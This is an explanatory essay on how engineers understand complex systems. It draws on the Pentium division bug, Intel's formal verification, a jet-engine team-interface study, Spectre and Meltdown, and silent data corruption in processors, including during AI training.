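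On 4 October he noticed that a sum from the Pentium differed from the same sum on a 486. He narrowed the range of numbers until he found a single calculation that the Pentium got wrong, 1/824633702441. Then he ruled out other possible causes one by one. A second Pentium, with another company's motherboard, gave the same error. A program in a different language and a spreadsheet also gave it, which ruled out the compiler. The error disappeared when he switched off the processor's floating-point unit. A 486 with the same type of internal connection (a PCI bus) gave the right answer. He then found the same error on a third Pentium, on display in an office supply shop. By 22 October he was certain that the fault was in the Pentium's floating-point unit.

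Nicely had no access to Intel's design. He could find the faulty module because he knew what the main modules of a computer were and could replace or bypass most of them. He also needed a processor with a different design for comparison, because every faulty Pentium gave the same wrong answer every time and comparing two of them would not have revealed the error. The error wasn't random, so it isn't covered by Filan's suggestion in the 2020 discussion that a simple allowance for random errors would make a company's understanding of a laptop complete enough.

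Intel's support staff had no explanation, and on 30 October he emailed about a dozen writers and magazines. Three days later, an Intel manager told him that the company already knew about the fault. Its engineers had found it that May or June, apparently while testing a similar unit for the next processor, and had samples of a corrected version ready. At first, Intel replaced chips only for customers who could convince it that they needed the accuracy. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December, and about a week later Intel offered a replacement to everyone. In January 1995 it announced a charge of $475 million.

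Intel had calculated that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter the error once every 27,000 years, while IBM calculated once every 24 days. IBM assumed 4.2 million divisions a day, compared with Intel's 1,000, and an error rate nearly 100 times higher. Gwennap thought IBM's argument was plainly wrong, because recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions. Nicely also sided more with Intel, pointing out that none of roughly a million users had noticed the fault in over a year. He still advised people to run critical calculations on two different systems.

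### What was wrong with the table

Outsiders worked out much of the mechanism before anyone examined the chip. Tim Coe, who designed floating-point units at another company, studied a list of failed divisions. The pattern in the divisors suggested that the chip produced two bits at a time, and the rarity of the errors suggested a particular type of adder. According to *Undocumented Corner*, a column in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, he built a model that predicted which other divisions would fail, then confirmed the predictions on a Pentium.

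Coe already knew how engineers build dividers, so he had only a few designs to consider. He could learn only so much from the chip's answers, because in many cells two different digits are equally good. Edelman notes that outsiders could determine the digits only in the five columns with a bad cell.

Intel said that a script for copying the table into the chip had left out a few entries. This reassured some engineers, including Mike Schmit, an assembly-language programmer, who told Dr. Dobb's that it "wasn't a conceptual design error". Thirty years later, Ken Shirriff examined the chip under a microscope, recorded where the table's circuit had transistors, and worked out what every cell contained. *Intel's $475 million error* (Shirriff, 2024) reports that 16 entries were missing, and that 11 of them were harmless because no division could reach them.

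Shirriff traces all 16 to a single mathematical mistake. Passing carries along all 64 bits at every step would have been too slow, so the Pentium stored the remainder as two numbers, a sum and a set of carries still to be added. For the table lookup, it added only the leading bits of each. This ignored any carry from the bits below, so the lookup could land one cell too low, a difference of 1/8. To allow for this, designers have to move some of the table's boundaries down by 1/8. Intel moved the top boundary down, but that one has to stay where it is because the lookup can also land in the higher cell.

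The missing entries are exactly the ones that a misplaced boundary would cut off, which would be a strange coincidence if a script had dropped them while copying. This makes Shirriff's explanation much more convincing than Intel's. However, examining the chip can't reveal how the engineers made the mistake. Shirriff suspects that what Intel called a script was the program that generated the table, which would make Intel's statement technically true but misleading.

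The Pentium contained a circuit that read every cell of this table and calculated a checksum, a number that would almost certainly change if any entry did. The circuit was meant to catch manufacturing defects, and the faulty chips passed because they contained exactly the table that Intel had intended. Other tests were unlikely to catch the error. Edelman quotes a colleague, Pratt, as saying that engineers won't try to write a test for an entry if they believe no calculation can reach it.

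For the corrected chip, Intel filled all the unused cells with 2, so the exact position of the top boundary no longer mattered. The new circuit was also about a third smaller, though Gwennap had reported that Intel added terms to it. A minimising program had probably compressed the table into rows of transistors, and it produces fewer rows when the regions have straight edges. In the original chip, Shirriff found the rows for the digits 1 and 2 mixed together in no apparent order, presumably because the program happened to leave them that way. Intel's engineers could use the circuit without knowing why the rows were in that order.

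Intel also recommended a software repair for the faulty chips. Before each division, the program checks the divisor for a dangerous pattern and, if it finds one, multiplies both numbers by 15/16. This leaves the quotient unchanged but gives the divisor a safe pattern. For 3,145,727, the leading bits change from 1.0111 to 1.0110. Programmers couldn't have trusted this repair from a list of wrong answers alone, because they had to know that the new divisor would be safe with any dividend.

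### Proving the execution engine correct

Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), two Intel engineers, write that the company has focused on formally verifying arithmetic circuits since the Pentium fault. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. Intel's main method for these circuits is symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulation runs the circuit on particular bits, such as a = 1 and b = 0. A symbolic simulation uses the variables a and b instead, and the software works out a formula for each wire. For example, the output of an AND gate with inputs a and b is "a and b". The software then checks whether the formula for the circuit's output is equivalent to the formula in the specification. If it is, the circuit is correct for every input.

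These formulas can become too large for a computer to handle, and much of the engineers' work goes into avoiding this. They can mark a signal as unknown if it shouldn't affect the output. If the output still comes out right, it is right for every value of that signal. They divide multiplication into stages and prove each one correct, and they treat division as one step repeated. For a divider like the Pentium's, the proof has to show that every step keeps the remainder in range, and the five bad table cells would have made the proof fail. The engineers also have to work out which cells the remainder can reach. Edelman warns that a checker without this information may reject a correct table.

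For the Core i7, Kaivola and colleagues verified the whole execution cluster in this way, covering more than 2,700 microinstructions. For each one, they proved that the result matches the specification under certain conditions. They needed these conditions because designers optimise their code for the inputs they expect, often so far that Kaivola and colleagues call it "almost wrong", meaning that it gives correct results only because other inputs never arrive.

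Some conditions concerned the inside of the cluster, and the team proved these by induction. They wrote about 800 statements about the circuit and showed that all of them hold once the chip has started up, and that if they hold at one clock tick, they hold at the next. Other conditions concerned signals from other clusters and could not be proved from the execution cluster alone, so the team turned each one into an automatic check that ran during simulations of the whole chip. These checks exposed many assumptions that the team had to correct.

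The team also verified that each unit receives the right data and that registers keep their contents when no instruction changes them, although it finished some of this work after tape-out. The proofs entirely replaced the cluster's coverage-driven testing, in which validators run random inputs until they have covered their list of situations. Intel kept the basic early tests, some tests of difficult cases and the simulations of the whole chip. The proofs took about 20 person-years. Five to eight people worked on them at any one time, about the size of an ordinary testing team for a cluster, or perhaps slightly larger.

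The proofs missed five faults. Simulations of the whole chip caught two. The other three reached the first silicon, and engineers had to fix them before production.

| Fault | When engineers found it | Why the proofs did not catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A store instruction signalled an event wrongly when it received negative infinity from another unit | After tape-out | The specification treated this case as one where any behaviour was acceptable |
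| Two threads sent out a setting at the same moment, and one value replaced the other | After tape-out | The team had not yet verified this logic |
| The chip reported the wrong type of memory error for certain addresses | After tape-out | The cluster followed its agreed protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol was wrong |
| A floating-point operation raised a warning flag when the result was exact | Before tape-out | The design and the specification both came from an earlier project and missed the same intended change |
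| Reading certain stored constants corrupted the flags of a later comparison | Before tape-out | The team had not yet verified this logic |

Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of these faults to incorrect specifications and two to unfinished work. In those three cases, as with the Pentium's checksum, engineers compared the circuit with a description that was itself wrong. The fourth fault shows that a second description helps much less if it comes from the same source as the first.

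The execution cluster had fewer faults in first silicon than any other cluster. This is limited evidence that proof works better than testing, because Kaivola and colleagues were assessing their own project, gave no figures for the other clusters, and were working on the type of circuit that best suits the method. The project does show that proof can replace most of the testing of a large module at a similar cost. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) reports that such proofs had been standard in virtually all Intel Core projects for two decades.

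The Core i7 proofs did not cover the other three clusters or the electrical behaviour of the chip. They also left out memory and caches, except for the signals these exchange with the execution cluster. They covered single microinstructions but not the microcode programs built from them. *Microcode Verification*, a 2014 paper, describes what its authors believed was the first project to connect proofs about microcode with proofs about the hardware beneath it on a processor that complex.

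The proofs also relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. The hardest microinstructions to specify were often internal ones without precise documentation. Two of the verifiers' main skills were predicting how the formulas would grow and finding the right statements for an induction, and Kaivola and colleagues describe both as "something of a black art".

### Known errors and first chips

Companies sell processors with errors they know about. Intel's 1995 list for the Pentium had 21 errata, or departures from the chip's specification, including the division fault. Intel and AMD still publish such lists. An entry usually describes when the error occurs, what it can cause and how to avoid it. Intel can also repair some errors after sale. The Pentium's microcode was permanently built into the silicon, but its successor, the Pentium Pro, had room for a patch of up to 60 microinstructions,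 which the computer loads each time it starts. According to Shirriff, Intel added the patch feature for its own debugging and realised after the division fault that it could also use it for repairs.

Design teams also find many errors between the first silicon and the chip that goes on sale. In the main industry survey, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents who worked on chips designed for manufacture reported first-silicon success, which means that the first version from the factory could go into production without revision. The figure was 14.4% in 2024. The survey comes from the Wilson Research Group and its sponsor, Siemens EDA, which sells verification software and so benefits if companies worry about verification.

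Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study: Executive Findings* (2026) counts 320 such respondents, so 5% is about 16 people. They worked on many types of chip, not just processors. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives earlier results of 32% for 2020 and 24% for 2022. These look like part of the same decline, but the survey's recruitment method changed in 2024, and Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against comparing exact values from before and after the change.

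The 95% of first chips with faults can still be useful. Intel expects its first silicon to boot an operating system, and it plans for months of further work. But the low rate suggests that design teams rarely understand a chip well enough to get everything right before they can test a real one, even though verification takes about half of the project's time. Teams now use AI for some of this work. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants report using it beyond trials, mostly to find the causes of failures, write tests and analyse coverage, but only 9% describe it as broadly integrated.

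Siemens EDA does not name a single cause for the decline, but its *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* argues that the hardest failures increasingly come from interactions between hardware, software, power and security, which different teams may own or nobody may have written down. A product can fail even when every block is correct and every proof succeeds. The survey doesn't establish that such failures caused the decline, but the third fault in the Core i7 table is a small example of one.

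Filan called laptops acceptably transparent to the companies that create them, though those companies' understanding has known gaps. A processor company has people who can explain each module and software to check the circuits that nobody reads. It also has a good chance of tracing a failure to its cause and then repairing it, avoiding it or at least documenting it publicly. The company can't promise that the design has no errors, and whether the remaining ones are acceptable depends on the user. The Pentium was good enough for almost everyone who wrote letters or kept accounts on it, but not for Nicely's sums. The hardest mistakes to catch are engineers' wrong assumptions about someone else's part, and a company can reduce these by choosing carefully where one team's work ends and another's begins.

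## How teams designing a jet engine divide what has to be known

Some of the hardest processor faults to catch lay between one team's part and another's. Researchers have counted the places in one jet engine where faults could arise between teams' parts. They listed which components depend on each other, then asked which design teams had talked. The reasoning behind such a division of work is older. Simon (1962) argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* that complex systems usually consist of parts within parts, and that this is a large part of why people can understand them at all.

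### Two watchmakers

Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them, and when Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only his work on the subassembly he was putting together.

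Hora has to complete 100 small subassemblies, 10 larger ones and the watch itself. That makes 111 assemblies of ten pieces, or 1,110 steps, compared with 1,000 for Tempus, so Tempus would be faster if nobody ever phoned. But suppose the chance of a call is 1 in 100 at every step. Hora then has about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of completing an assembly without a call, while Tempus has about a 43 in a million chance (0.99^1000) of completing a watch without one.

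Simon calculated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. MIT's reading guide to the paper credits Nancy Lynch with pointing out that the calculation is wrong, though only by a factor of two. If p is the chance of a call at each step, the average number of steps it takes to get n in a row without one is

(1/(1 − p)^n − 1) / p

For p = 0.01, this gives about 2.3 million steps for Tempus. Each of Hora's assemblies takes 10.57 steps on average, so his watch takes about 1,170, and Tempus needs nearly 2,000 times as many. Simon had counted five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts. Hora loses roughly that much when a phone call interrupts him, but most of his attempts succeed and take all ten steps.

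The ratio depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If calls are a tenth as frequent, it falls to about 1.5. Subassemblies help when work often goes wrong and a failure destroys whatever isn't yet stable.

Simon's watchmakers are building a machine, but another of his examples is closer to understanding one. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a burglar who can only try whole combinations needs 50 billion billion attempts on average. If a defect makes each dial click at its correct setting, the burglar needs only about 500. An engineer who can check one module without the others has much the same advantage.

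The clicks help only because the right setting of one dial doesn't depend on the other nine. The parts of real systems are rarely so independent, so Simon described a weaker property, near-decomposability, in which subsystems affect one another much more weakly than the parts within each subsystem do. He pictured a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, fairly good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at about the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently over a few hours, and over days it responds only to the average temperatures of the other rooms, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

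Someone studying how two rooms affect each other can therefore ignore the cubicles. Simon thought this structure helps people understand complex systems, but he admitted that systems might seem to have it partly because people fail to notice or understand the ones that don't. He didn't try to settle how much of each was true.

### Fifty-four components and sixty teams

*The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) studies the PW4098, a large airliner engine that Pratt & Whitney, where Rowles worked, developed from an earlier design. The engine had eight systems, such as the fan and the combustion chamber, made up of 54 components. Pratt & Whitney gave each component its own design team and grouped the teams by system. Another six teams had no component and were responsible for making the engine work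 as a whole. One of these dealt with rotordynamics, the behaviour of the spinning parts.

The researchers first asked experts on the engine which components depended on which others to work properly. The researchers call any such dependence an "interface", whether or not anybody has written down rules for it. In the low-pressure turbine, for example, vibration can pass from the fixed vanes to the blades, and the teams designing them have to prevent this. The experts considered five kinds of dependence (spatial, structural, material, energy and information) and scored each from −2 to +2. Sosa and colleagues added up the five scores, ignoring their signs, and called an interface strong if the total was more than 4. They found 569 interfaces, 250 of them strong, counting each direction between two components separately.

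They then surveyed key team members about which other teams they had asked directly for technical information during detailed design. They got answers from 57 of the 60 teams, and assumed that communication with the other three went both ways. This gave 423 interactions among the 54 component teams. Because every component had exactly one team, they could overlay the two maps.

| | Component depends on the other | No dependence listed |
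|---|---|---|
| Its team asked the other team for information | 349 | 74 |
| Its team did not ask | 220 | 2,219 |

Sosa and colleagues report that the two maps agree in 90% of cases, but most of these are the 2,219 cases with neither an interface nor a conversation. Teams discussed only 61% of the interfaces.

The engine was nearly decomposable in a loose sense. About 70% of the possible dependences between components in the same system existed, compared with 13% of those between components in different systems, and fewer of the dependences between systems were strong. But almost eight times as many dependences were possible between systems as within them, so 338 of the 569 interfaces crossed from one system to another. If engineers had talked only to their own group, they would have missed more than half of what their components depended on.

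### The interfaces nobody discussed

Most of the missing communication was between groups. In the online supplement to their paper, Sosa and colleagues separate the interfaces by the systems they connect. They call a system modular if its outside interfaces are mostly with a few neighbouring systems. Six of the eight systems were modular. The other two, the mechanical components and the "externals and controls", were integrative, meaning they had interfaces throughout the engine.

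| Where the interface lay | Number | Share that teams discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Within one system | 231 | 81% |
| Between systems, at least one of them integrative | 228 | 54% |
| Between two modular systems | 110 | 36% |

About 176 of the 220 undiscussed interfaces lay between groups. The share of interfaces that teams discussed was lowest between the modular systems, where a designer might feel safest ignoring neighbouring systems. However, the extra effect of modularity was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for dependences that ran through a third component.

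The engineers were selective about whom they consulted in other groups. Teams in different groups talked in about 2% of cases when there was no listed interface between them, and in 48% when there was one. Within a group, the figures were about 22% and 81%. Using statistical models that allowed for how much more teams talked within their groups, Sosa and colleagues found that the link between interfaces and conversations was stronger across group boundaries than within them. They had expected it to be weaker.

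The engineers were worse at judging which of these interfaces mattered most. Overall, teams discussed 72% of strong interfaces and 53% of weak ones. For interfaces between groups, they discussed 54% of strong ones and 45% of weak ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In later interviews, engineers confirmed that they had thought many strong interfaces with other groups were weak, and so had made no plans to deal with them.

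Teams may have understood interfaces they didn't discuss. Because the PW4098 was based on an existing engine, a team might have had no reason to ask about an interface that hadn't changed. Teams could also learn what they needed from a third team, although Sosa and colleagues found evidence of this only within groups. The weak interfaces that teams did miss usually reduced performance or durability slightly, which can still become expensive over an engine's 25 to 30 years of service. The project as a whole set new industry standards for speed and cost.

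But two strong interfaces that teams missed, both between modular systems, caused major setbacks. One led to excessive loads in early tests, which damaged the hardware so badly that the company had to redesign components and rebuild test engines. The other shortened the life of a critical component, and nobody found out until the first engines had entered service. This was much more expensive to fix, because the company was already producing engines with the fault.

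Pratt & Whitney had tried to prevent such failures. Its teams regularly updated a Component Requirements Document, partly so that they would have to talk to other groups. This kind of contact worked in one case, when a low-pressure turbine team realised that a test planned for the fan would send high loads through the engine and arranged to meet a fan team. In two other cases, teams followed the written requirements and saw no need to meet, but the document had left out some of the loads passing between their components, and these caused problems later. Intel's Core i7 had a similar fault, in which a cluster correctly followed a protocol that was wrong.

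The experts' list of interfaces was incomplete too. Of the 74 conversations that matched no listed interface, 25 were between modular systems, and many of these concerned real dependencies the experts had missed. Some teams used their experience of earlier engines to look for such dependencies before tests could reveal them. After the study, the company made particular teams responsible for several of these interfaces in its next engine. One new team dealt with the loads that spread through an engine when a fan blade breaks off.

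The PW4098 supports Filan's view that nobody has to understand every part, since no component team designed more than one of the engine's 54 components. But somebody did have to understand what passed between the parts, because correct accounts of two components could still leave out a load between them. Six integration teams looked after the whole engine and talked to almost everyone, but this wasn't enough to prevent the expensive failures.

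### Why engine makers understand parts they buy

Engine makers also buy components from other companies, so some of these boundaries lie between firms. An engineer who uses an adder can rely on its interface and ignore the gates inside it. An engine maker might expect to buy a control system in the same way, by specifying what it must do and leaving its internal design to the supplier.

Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, studied engine control systems and concluded that engine makers need to know more than they use to make their own parts, because the technologies in a product develop at different speeds and its parts affect each other in some unpredictable ways. Suppose the electronics in a control unit improve quickly while the fuel valves stay the same. A new unit might send commands faster than the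 valves can respond, and an engine maker that knew only the old specification might not realise that it should have covered command speed.

Brusoni and Prencipe (2001) call a company that coordinates this knowledge a systems integrator, and argue that its capabilities have to cover more fields than its in-house work. The supplier of a control unit has to know how to make one that meets the specification, but not how the rest of the engine behaves. The integrator doesn't need the supplier's detailed knowledge of manufacturing, but it has to know enough about the unit's inner workings to write the specification and judge the supplier's product. It also has to work out what else in the engine must change when the unit does.

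Acha, Brusoni and Prencipe found some evidence for this elsewhere in aerospace. In *Exploring the Miracle*, they used patents to trace who holds knowledge about aircraft structures, systems and instruments, and concluded that specialists supply the depth while integrators need the broadest range. Patents are a rough measure, because they record what a company has invented and not everything its engineers understand. But the finding fits the engine case, where the costly mistakes came from dependences that the written requirements had left out. A company that knew only those requirements would have had little chance of noticing the omission.

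### Whether organisations mirror their products

Pratt & Whitney organised its teams to match the structure of its engine. The mirroring hypothesis predicts that organisations generally do this, so that ties between people, such as communication or a shared employer, follow the technical dependencies in their work. In *The mirroring hypothesis*, Colfer and Baldwin (2016) argue that mirroring saves scarce mental effort. If engineers mostly talk to the people whose parts affect theirs, they can ignore almost everybody else.

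Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies and found that mirroring was common, though not universal, within firms and across industries. But where technology changes quickly, they think a company will probably do better with partial mirroring, in which it knows about more than the work it does itself, like the engine makers who understand components they don't make. Companies can also break the pattern deliberately, either by dividing a product into modules that all stay inside one firm, or by building close long-term relationships with outside suppliers.

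Finding out whether a mismatch does harm requires separate evidence. Sosa and colleagues had only a few examples of harmful mismatches, all from a single project. *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality* examines this question at a major car company, using warranty repairs to measure quality. Quality had an inverted-U relationship with a part's centrality in the network of components, so it did not simply get worse as parts became more central. A manager who looked for trouble only in the most central parts could therefore miss problems in other parts.

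The clearest exceptions to mirroring come from studies of open collaborative projects, most of them in software. Colfer and Baldwin argue that digital technology gives these groups other ways to coordinate. In open-source software, for instance, a programmer can read someone else's module, change it and run the tests without speaking to its author. A survey like the one at Pratt & Whitney would count the interface as undiscussed, even if the programmer understood it perfectly. Engineers can do without some conversations if inspecting the other part directly shows them what they need to know.

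## Processor faults that the layered description did not show

The loads that damaged Pratt & Whitney's test engines passed between components in a way nobody had planned for. In January 2018, researchers disclosed a comparable gap in the documents that hardware and software engineers share. The documents left out how long operations took, and a program could obtain another program's secret data by measuring those times. Since then, companies that run very large numbers of processors have found that up to about one chip in 1,000 sometimes gives wrong answers without warning.

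### How a correct processor could leak data

An adder's truth table leaves out how long the carries take to settle, and a processor's instruction set also largely leaves out timing. Designers can choose how the chip executes an instruction and how quickly, as long as the registers and memory end up with the right contents.

Designers have used much of this freedom to deal with slow memory. A value from main memory may take several hundred clock cycles to arrive, so the processor keeps copies of recently used data in caches, small stores that it can read much faster. If the program's next step depends on a value that still hasn't arrived, the processor predicts which path the program will take, saves the contents of its registers, and runs ahead along that path. Engineers call this speculative execution. When the value arrives, the processor keeps the work if the prediction was right. Otherwise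 it restores the saved registers and takes the other path. Either way, the program gets the same results as it would on a chip that waited.

But restoring the registers doesn't restore the cache. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) showed in *Spectre Attacks* that an attacker can use this to learn secrets. Suppose a program contains a check that prevents it from reading a secret. A processor that wrongly guesses the check will pass may briefly read the secret anyway and fetch data from a memory address that depends on it. It then throws the result away, but the fetched data stays in the cache. Another program can time its own reads to find out what is there, and so learn something about the secret. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated this on processors from Intel and AMD and on ARM-based chips from Samsung and Qualcomm. An attacker could read data this way but not change it.

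Meltdown is a related flaw in how processors protect the operating system's memory. A processor has to stop any ordinary program that tries to read that memory. The affected chips did stop the program, but only after starting on later instructions, which could use the forbidden data and leave a trace in the cache. Meltdown doesn't depend on a wrong guess about a program's path. Kocher and colleagues described it as specific to Intel.

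An engineer who checked the registers and memory of a Spectre-vulnerable chip against its instruction set would have found nothing wrong. The description was incomplete rather than false. Engineers can discover a false description by comparing it with the machine, as Nicely did when he found that the Pentium gave wrong quotients. The same comparison won't reveal an omission, because it covers only the properties that the description mentions.

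A true but incomplete description can lead people to believe something false. The processor did restore its registers after a wrong guess, and people concluded that wrong guesses had no security implications, an assumption that Kocher and colleagues report. This is a serious example of what Shah called a leaky abstraction. It also shows a difficulty with Filan's definition of a faithful description, which allows irrelevant differences from the original. Two chips that differ only in what they leave in the cache are equivalent for someone adding up prices, but not for someone storing passwords on a shared server. Engineers therefore have to know what a description is for before they can judge whether it is faithful.

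### Why nobody combined the pieces sooner

Specialists had known most of the necessary facts for years. Researchers had been extracting secret keys from physical side effects, such as a device's power consumption, since the late 1990s. They published papers on attacks through cache timing in 2005 and through branch prediction, the mechanism that makes the guesses, in 2007. Every designer of a fast processor knew about speculative execution.

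Kocher and colleagues identify two assumptions that together left a security gap. Processor designers made sure that a wrong guess would not change a program's results, and people assumed this was enough for security. Cryptographers protected their programs against cache attacks but considered only the instructions that a program officially executes. To see the problem, someone had to know that abandoned instructions change the cache and think about what an attacker could learn from those changes. Both groups used the instruction set, which gave them no reason to discuss this.

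Secrecy and commercial pressure probably contributed. Outsiders had to work out by experiment how Intel's branch predictor behaved, and Kocher and colleagues found that it used 20 bits of an instruction's address, where an earlier team had reported 30. They also blame the industry's long focus on speed. This evidence doesn't show what engineers inside the companies knew, or whether anyone raised the problem and was ignored. By 2017, security researcher Anders Fogh had published an unsuccessful attempt to read an operating system's memory, and Google's security team Project Zero had independently found some of the same flaws as Kocher and colleagues.

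Nobody had really understood one important aspect of these processors, which is what a program can learn about another program on the same chip. But engineers had designed and already understood the predictor, the cache and the restored registers, and Kocher and colleagues used these to explain the leak. Makers and programmers could then act on the explanation. KAISER, a change to how operating systems separate their memory from other programs, protected against Meltdown but not Spectre. Intel engineers who read a draft of the Spectre paper said they would redefine an instruction called `lfence` so that it blocks speculative execution. It already seemed to do so in tests, but programmers couldn't rely on this until Intel promised it.

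Understanding the mechanism did not give engineers a complete repair. Stopping all speculation would make processors much slower, and protecting only the cache would leave other traces, such as how busy a multiplier is. Kocher and colleagues called the available software and microcode measures stop-gaps. They wanted instruction sets to specify what information a processor may reveal, as a common rule for programmers and chip designers. *SoK* (2021), a study of software defences against Spectre, introduces formal definitions of security for this purpose. Without such a definition, nobody can prove that a program is safe, because it isn't clear what must be proved.

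Researchers have since found leaks in the repairs too. In May 2025, a team at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw called Branch Privilege Injection in hardware that Intel had added to stop ordinary programs from influencing the guesses the processor makes for the operating system. The predictor updated its entries after a slight delay. If the processor switched to the operating system before an update finished, the predictor could record an ordinary program's entry as the operating system's. Intel issued a microcode update. As with the original flaw, programs still produced correct results, and the problem lay in the timing.

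### Chips that silently give wrong answers

Every chip of an affected type had the Spectre flaw, but other faults exist only in particular chips. In 2021, Meta's engineers described a processor that had caused a database to lose files. One of its cores (parts that can each run a program by themselves) calculated 1.1^53, rounded down, as 0 instead of 156. The same core correctly gave 142 for 1.1^52. The program used the 0 as a file's size, so it treated the file as empty.

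Engineers call it silent data corruption when a processor returns a wrong result without crashing or reporting an error. The cause is usually a manufacturing defect that the factory's tests missed, or a defect that developed early in the chip's life. That particular chip then does not behave as the instruction set specifies, even though the instruction set describes the design correctly.

*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that Google had found a few such "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, gave a more exact figure for Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company. They tested more than a million of its processors over 32 months, using 633 test programs from the chips' manufacturer. They found 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000, and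 the manufacturer confirmed every one. Meta had reported a roughly similar rate, with hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives a later and higher estimate from Google of about 1,000 chips per million, with a range from 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms. Mitra and colleagues also estimate that about 5,000 chips per million have some defect that the factory missed, including defects that cause crashes, while the industry expects 500 at most. These rates depend on how thoroughly a company looks for faults. Mitra and colleagues treat their figures for the 11 platforms as lower bounds, and Wang and colleagues know of faults that their test programs could not detect.

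### Testing the uniform error rate

If hardware errors occurred at the uniform random rate Filan assumed for laptops, every chip would be equally likely to make the next error, regardless of what it was calculating or how many errors it had already made.

The evidence from data centres contradicts this. When Mitra and colleagues tested processors they knew to be faulty, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips and one produces errors at this rate. In a year of continuous checking, that chip would produce about seven wrong outputs and the other 999 would produce none from this cause. If the same average error rate applied equally to every chip, the company would still expect about seven wrong outputs, but they would almost certainly come from seven different chips.

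Errors also cluster within the faulty chips. Wang and colleagues report several patterns at Alibaba:

| Level | What they found |
|---|---|
| Chip design | The rate ranged from 0.08 to 9.29 faulty processors per 10,000 |
| Core | About half of the faulty processors had only one bad core. In some of the others, the same fault appeared in every core, but up to several orders of magnitude more often in some cores than in others |
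| Operation | Of 27 processors they studied closely, 19 made errors in calculations and 8 failed to keep shared data consistent. None did both |
| Conditions | Some faults appeared only at certain temperatures or under heavy load |

The ten faulty processors that they describe individually each failed between 1 and 25 of the 633 test programs. The chip that failed only one would presumably run many ordinary programs correctly.

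Some of the clustering by operation may come from the definition of a silent error. Wang and colleagues point out that a fault in a feature the operating system uses constantly may crash the machine, and so not count as silent. They also found that errors in floating-point numbers tended to affect the digits and not the exponent, which makes the errors small and hard to notice. This is weak evidence of clustering, because digits take up 52 of the 64 bits in a standard floating-point number, so random errors would mostly fall there too. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) gives better evidence of structure within results. It simulates faults in the gates of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that most AI companies use, and reports errors that change several bits at once and follow the groups in which the chip runs its threads.

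Filan's model fits errors caused by radiation better, since a stray particle can hit any chip. For manufacturing defects, he could use a two-part model in which each chip has perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of being defective, and a defective chip repeatedly makes errors in certain operations. Nobody has to understand every gate to use this model, so his larger argument still holds.

But the correction changes how engineers should protect a system. Filan hoped that errors in separate modules would be independent, but two modules running on the same bad core may fail together. Rerunning a calculation on the same core can still help, because whether a defect causes an error may depend on the chip's internal state, which is usually different the second time. Mitra and colleagues therefore don't consider identical repeated errors a major concern in complex chips. Clustering also helps the owner of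 a large fleet, who can reduce errors by removing the bad chips, which would not work if all chips had the same error rate.

Google uses the clustering to find bad chips. One of its rules flags a core if the operating system's central program has crashed on it at least five times in 30 days, in at least three different functions, and if the core accounts for at least 80% of the processor's crashes. A software bug would tend to crash the same function on many cores, while a hardware defect usually stays on one core and disturbs whatever runs there. The rule would find almost nothing if errors were uniform. In more than 70% of cases, further tests confirmed that the core was silently corrupting data, and in fewer than 10% they found no sign of it. The rest were unclear.

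### Errors during AI training

A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks and repeatedly combines their results, so one bad chip can affect the whole model. At Google's estimated rate, 16,000 chips would include about 16 that corrupt data. Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on up to 16,000 GPUs and attributed six of the unplanned interruptions in a 54-day period, or 1.4%, to silent corruption. Google estimated that silent corruption affected its training of Gemini every week or two. These figures count only the corruption that somebody noticed.

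Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 machines that a cloud company had removed from service. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, using software that gave identical results on all healthy machines, so any difference came from the faulty hardware. Three of the 15 made no errors in the first experiment, although they had failed the company's tests. In one type of calculation, the worst machine got about 3% of the values wrong, and another got fewer than one in 10 billion wrong. On several machines the errors came in bursts, which is further evidence against a uniform error rate.

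The effect on training was usually small. Even in the worst step, the processor errors changed the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the weights) by about 5% of its size. Models trained on faulty machines learned about as well as those trained on healthy ones but ended up with different weights. But in some later runs on specialised data, the model's error suddenly jumped, and in a few cases this ruined the weights. A developer who watches only the model's average error might therefore not notice that processor errors have changed the model.

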